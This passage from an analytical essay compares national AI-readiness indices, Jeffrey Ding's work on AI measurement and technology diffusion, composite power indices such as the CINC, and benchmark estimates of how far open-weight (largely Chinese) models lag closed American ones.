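Levy Yeyati offers five explanations for why the indices disagree. Their builders define AI readiness differently, miss activity that is hard to count (such as informal innovation and work documented in languages other than English), use data that lag behind the technology, apply one framework to very different countries, and build in political assumptions that governments then treat as goals. The first explains a lot. The others are real criticisms of the indices but weaker explanations of why they disagree. If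 every builder overlooked informal innovation in Kenya or Brazil, the rankings would share a bias and might agree more closely. Levy Yeyati doesn't estimate how much each explanation contributes.

Indices with different purposes should be expected to rank countries differently. Oxford Insights assesses whether governments can use AI in public services, and the IMF assesses whether economies can adapt to it. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers human rights, and Levy Yeyati acknowledges that Going Digital isn't specifically about AI. A country can build excellent models and protect rights badly, so there is no contradiction in its scoring well on one index and poorly on another. Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, reviews nine such indices, including one on democratic values and one limited to Latin America.

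I think this reply answers most of the low correlations.

It doesn't cover all of them. When Levy Yeyati compared only the innovation and research parts of six indices, the average correlation was still just 0.58, although even those parts don't measure quite the same thing.

Two indices can also be highly correlated and still disagree widely about individual countries. Tortoise's and Stanford's indices have a correlation of 0.88, one of the highest in the study, yet their 2025 editions rank India more than a dozen places apart. The United States and China score so far above everyone else that agreement about those two countries alone can produce a high correlation, even if the indices order the rest quite differently.

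## What Ding's later work and other tests say about such scores

About a year after the AIPI came out, Ding set the single score aside. In June 2019 he testified about what he called the AI abstraction problem before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. People use "AI" for everything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms, which makes the term nearly useless for deciding which country is ahead. Someone who says China leads in AI could mean that it publishes more papers, has better facial recognition or has more people paying by phone.

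### Three comparisons in place of one score

Ding's remedy was to break AI down by inputs and outputs, by layers of the AI value chain, and by subfields. The evidence behind the 2018 index shows why each distinction matters.

The AIPI averaged inputs and outputs together. Its research score for China combined the country's 13.1% share of the world's AI experts with its 20.5% share of AAAI presentations. Assessing Chinese researchers' productivity would require the two figures separately.

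The value chain runs from a foundation of chips and basic software, through general technologies such as speech recognition, to finished applications. China was weakest in the foundation. Its chip industry had raised 4.3% as much money as the American one, while its AI start-ups took 48% of the world's funding in 2017. In the AIPI, start-up funding could offset the weakness in chips, but even a well-funded face-recognition company still has to buy chips.

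Three computer-vision companies raised roughly a fifth of Chinese start-up funding in 2017, which is good evidence of Chinese strength in vision but almost no evidence about language or robotics.

Ding concluded that the United States still had structural advantages in research quality, the foundation layer and important subfields. This agrees with the AIPI that the United States was ahead, without the claim that China was half as capable. But comparing parts of AI separately still relies on the same shaky counts of experts and companies, and there are now more comparisons to choose between.

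### Innovation and diffusion

Ding (2024) also argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that nearly all measures of technological power give too much weight to invention, a criticism that applies to his own index. His shorter essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), defines innovation capacity as a country's ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, and diffusion capacity as its ability to spread and adopt existing innovations across its economy.

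The distinction between innovating and spreading technology matters most when a country is much better at one than the other. Ding gives two historical examples. The United States in the late nineteenth century was good at spreading technology before it led the world in science, while the Soviet Union after the Second World War had excellent scientists but spread their work badly. A measure of innovation alone would have underrated the American economy's prospects and overrated the Soviet economy's.

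To see which kind of country China is, Ding used the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of 131 economies published by the World Intellectual Property Organization and its partners. He sorted its 2020 indicators into two groups, innovation capacity and diffusion capacity, and averaged each country's ranks within each group. For example, the first group includes spending by a country's largest research companies, and the second includes access to computers and the internet.

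| | Average rank on innovation | Average rank on diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | About 34 places lower |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

On innovation the two countries are about two places apart, and on diffusion about 20.

This is a clever use of somebody else's index, but it is still a composite measure, so some of the earlier objections apply. An average of ranks ignores how far apart countries' scores are. If the countries ranked from 27th to 47th have similar scores, a 20-place gap could mean very little. Sorting the indicators also takes judgment, because many fit either group. University research with industry, for example, could count as invention or as a way of spreading it.

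The United States also drops 15 places between the two columns, nearly half as far as China, which suggests that China's weakness in diffusion isn't the only cause of its drop. A likely reason is that measures of diffusion tend to be rates, such as the share of people online, and small rich countries do well on rates. Some measures of innovation, such as the spending of the three biggest research companies, favour large countries. Part of the gap between the columns may therefore come from comparing measures of scale with measures of intensity. Even so, China drops about 19 places more than the United States, and the method seems unlikely to explain all of that difference.

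Ding limits his claim to long-run economic growth. In testimony to the same commission, Ding (2023) accepted that measures of innovation may deserve priority when the question is about prestige, control of global supply chains or military power. This concedes a lot in the case of AI, because much of the alarm about China in 2017 concerned those things. A government worried about cyberattacks has good reason to care which country has the best model this year, whether or not that country's factories use it.

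### Is China slow to adopt AI?

None of the AIPI's eight proxies measures AI adoption. The closest is the number of mobile users, which measures the spread of phones. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding applies the diffusion argument directly to AI and finds that China has trouble putting AI to use. His evidence is limited adoption of earlier information technology, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. Most of this evidence is indirect because it concerns the conditions for adopting AI, and a country can do better than its conditions suggest.

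Direct figures on generative AI use in 2025 disagree. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China used it in the second half of the year, compared with 28% in the United States, which would support Ding. But the China Internet Network Information Center, which reports to the Chinese government, counted 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. If that's right, China's rate was higher than Microsoft's figure for the United States.

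Microsoft starts from data on the use of its own products and adjusts for the use it can't see, which is harder in a country where most people use domestic apps. The Chinese agency relies on surveys and has reasons to prefer a high number. Neither figure measures exactly what Ding means by diffusion, since both count a student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay as a user and give no more weight to a factory that has reorganised its production line around AI.

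Adding adoption to the AIPI as a fifth driver would probably raise China's score, because the index uses world shares. China has about four times as many people as the United States, and even on Microsoft's estimate it would have more than twice as many AI users. But Ding's diffusion argument is about how thoroughly a country uses technology, which he thinks is a weakness for China. A driver based on total users would give China credit for its population instead.

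### Do composite scores predict anything?

AI indices are too new to have much of a track record, so the best evidence comes from an older index built in nearly the same way as Ding's. Since the 1960s the Correlates of War project, a group of scholars who collect data on conflict, has measured national power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It is the simple average of a country's share of the world total in six categories: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel.

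The CINC put China at 19.9% of world power in 2007 and the United States at 14.2%. Taken literally, this means China was 40% more powerful, though few people who studied the two militaries at the time would have agreed. China scored higher because it had far more people and made far more steel, and the index gives each of those as much weight as military spending.

In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested whether the CINC can predict who gets their way in militarised disputes, where countries threaten or use force. Scholars usually turn the index into a capability ratio, which is one country's score divided by the two countries' combined score. (On the AIPI, China's ratio against the United States would be 17.1 / 49.6, or 34%.) The capability ratio predicted dispute outcomes barely better than random guessing.

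Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning on past disputes to find the best way to combine the same underlying data. The resulting score predicted outcomes about ten times as well. Replacing the capability ratio with this score in 18 earlier analyses usually improved the fit, both on the data used to build the statistical models and on data held back from them. It also overturned a finding by Reed and colleagues, who had studied in 2008 how conflict depends on the match between a country's power and the benefits it enjoys. With the new score, conflict was always most likely when the country with the fewest benefits had most of the power.

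The components stayed the same. Data on steel, soldiers and population contained a good deal of information about disputes, but a simple average lost most of it. That is worrying for the AIPI, which also averages world shares with weights nobody has checked against an outcome.

The test is a little unfair to the CINC. A much weaker country often backs down before a dispute starts, so the disputes that do happen are disproportionately ones where the outcome was in doubt. This makes the overall balance of power look less useful than it really is. A tenfold improvement on a score that predicts almost nothing can also still leave a lot unpredicted. But the disputes that do happen are the relevant ones if you want to predict a particular confrontation. *Deficiency of Disparity* similarly criticizes theories of great-power conflict that rely on the CINC or GDP, and points to wars in which doctrine,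 readiness and the ability to move forces mattered more than national totals.

Composite measures can be improved by changing what they measure as well as how they weight it. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, describes an alternative that Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020, which subtracts the cost of keeping the population at subsistence level from GDP. A large, poor population then no longer counts as a source of strength. The AIPI could make a similar adjustment for mobile users, since they help an AI industry only to the extent that someone can collect and use their data.

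Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, goes further and argues that a single total of national power makes little or no sense, because resources don't convert easily into one another and which ones matter depends on what a country is trying to do and to whom. Scholars built the CINC to look for broad patterns across history, and Kitchen thinks policymakers make a category mistake when they use it to judge what a state can do next. He also gives the example of Nigeria, which revised its GDP statistics in 2014 and raised the measured size of its economy by 89% overnight. An index based on GDP would have rated Nigeria almost twice as powerful, though nothing in the country had changed.

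Kitchen would instead assess each domain separately, much as Ding did in 2019. Kitchen's objection is weaker against an AI index than against the CINC, because AI is a narrower subject than power. It still applies to some extent, because chips and conference papers aren't interchangeable either.

It may be hard to do for AI what Carroll and Kenkel did for military power, because they had a long record of disputes to learn from and the AIPI has only one pair of scores. Those scores put the United States ahead in 2017, and it is still ahead, but a forecast of no change would also have been right. Tortoise forecast that China would overtake the United States between 2024 and 2029, a period with three years left. The Observer's and Stanford's indices now have several years of data on dozens of countries, so a researcher could check whether early scores predicted which countries later built strong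 models. Until someone does, there is little reason to treat the weights in any of these indices as more than opinions.

### Measuring the models directly

A more obvious way to compare countries now is to test their AI systems, because general-purpose language models can all be given the same tests. Ding could hardly have done this in 2018, when a face-recognition program and a translation program had no test in common.

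Most of China's best-known models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the leading American ones are closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

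The figure depends on the date of measurement. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew to 93 days over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared. The figure also compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so on this measure the United States trails China by about three months, even though its closed models lead the world.

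Other tests find longer lags, particularly in cybersecurity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months on its general index. In another Epoch analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, China's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models and reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

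The choice of test matters as much as the choice of subject. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combined 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
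| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the questions can end up in its training data. The private figures are therefore probably more accurate for abilities that developers haven't tuned for, and three months looks like the low end of the range. The general measures also share some of the problems of composite indices, because they combine many benchmarks into one number and somebody had to choose the benchmarks.

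### How a few months and two to one can both be right

A lag of a few months is compatible with a score of 17 against 33, even though the score suggests a large gap and the lag a small one. In a field that grows this fast, a large difference in quantity can correspond to a short difference in time.

Computing power provides an example of how to convert a ratio between two countries into a time lag. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI computing capacity the world adds is doubling every nine months. If two countries' additions both grow at that rate, a country that adds half as much as the other is nine months behind.

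China's actual deficit in computing is much larger. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. At the same rate of growth, that ratio of 7.2 to 1 would be a lag of about 26 months. Chinese models are therefore much closer to the frontier than one would expect from China's share of computing power.

One reason is that a benchmark tests a single copy of a model, so the score would be the same whether a lab could run a thousand copies or a hundred million. To score well, a Chinese lab needs enough chips to train one very good system, not as many as the whole American industry, and it can learn from published research and rivals' products. The chip shortage instead limits how many experiments its researchers can run and how many customers it can serve at once.

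Even computing power has to be measured carefully. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, 何 (2026) writes that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips and faces export controls. An index that counted chips would nearly double China's share. The data come mainly from customs records, which can miss domestically made and smuggled chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

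Tests of public models also leave out private ones, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with those. The real gap is wider than three months if American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do, and narrower if the opposite is true.

The benchmarks don't measure adoption. Once Kimi's weights are public, a manufacturer in Ohio can run the model as easily as one in Guangdong, provided it has the chips. The model's score still counts as a Chinese achievement, even if the American firm gets more use out of it.
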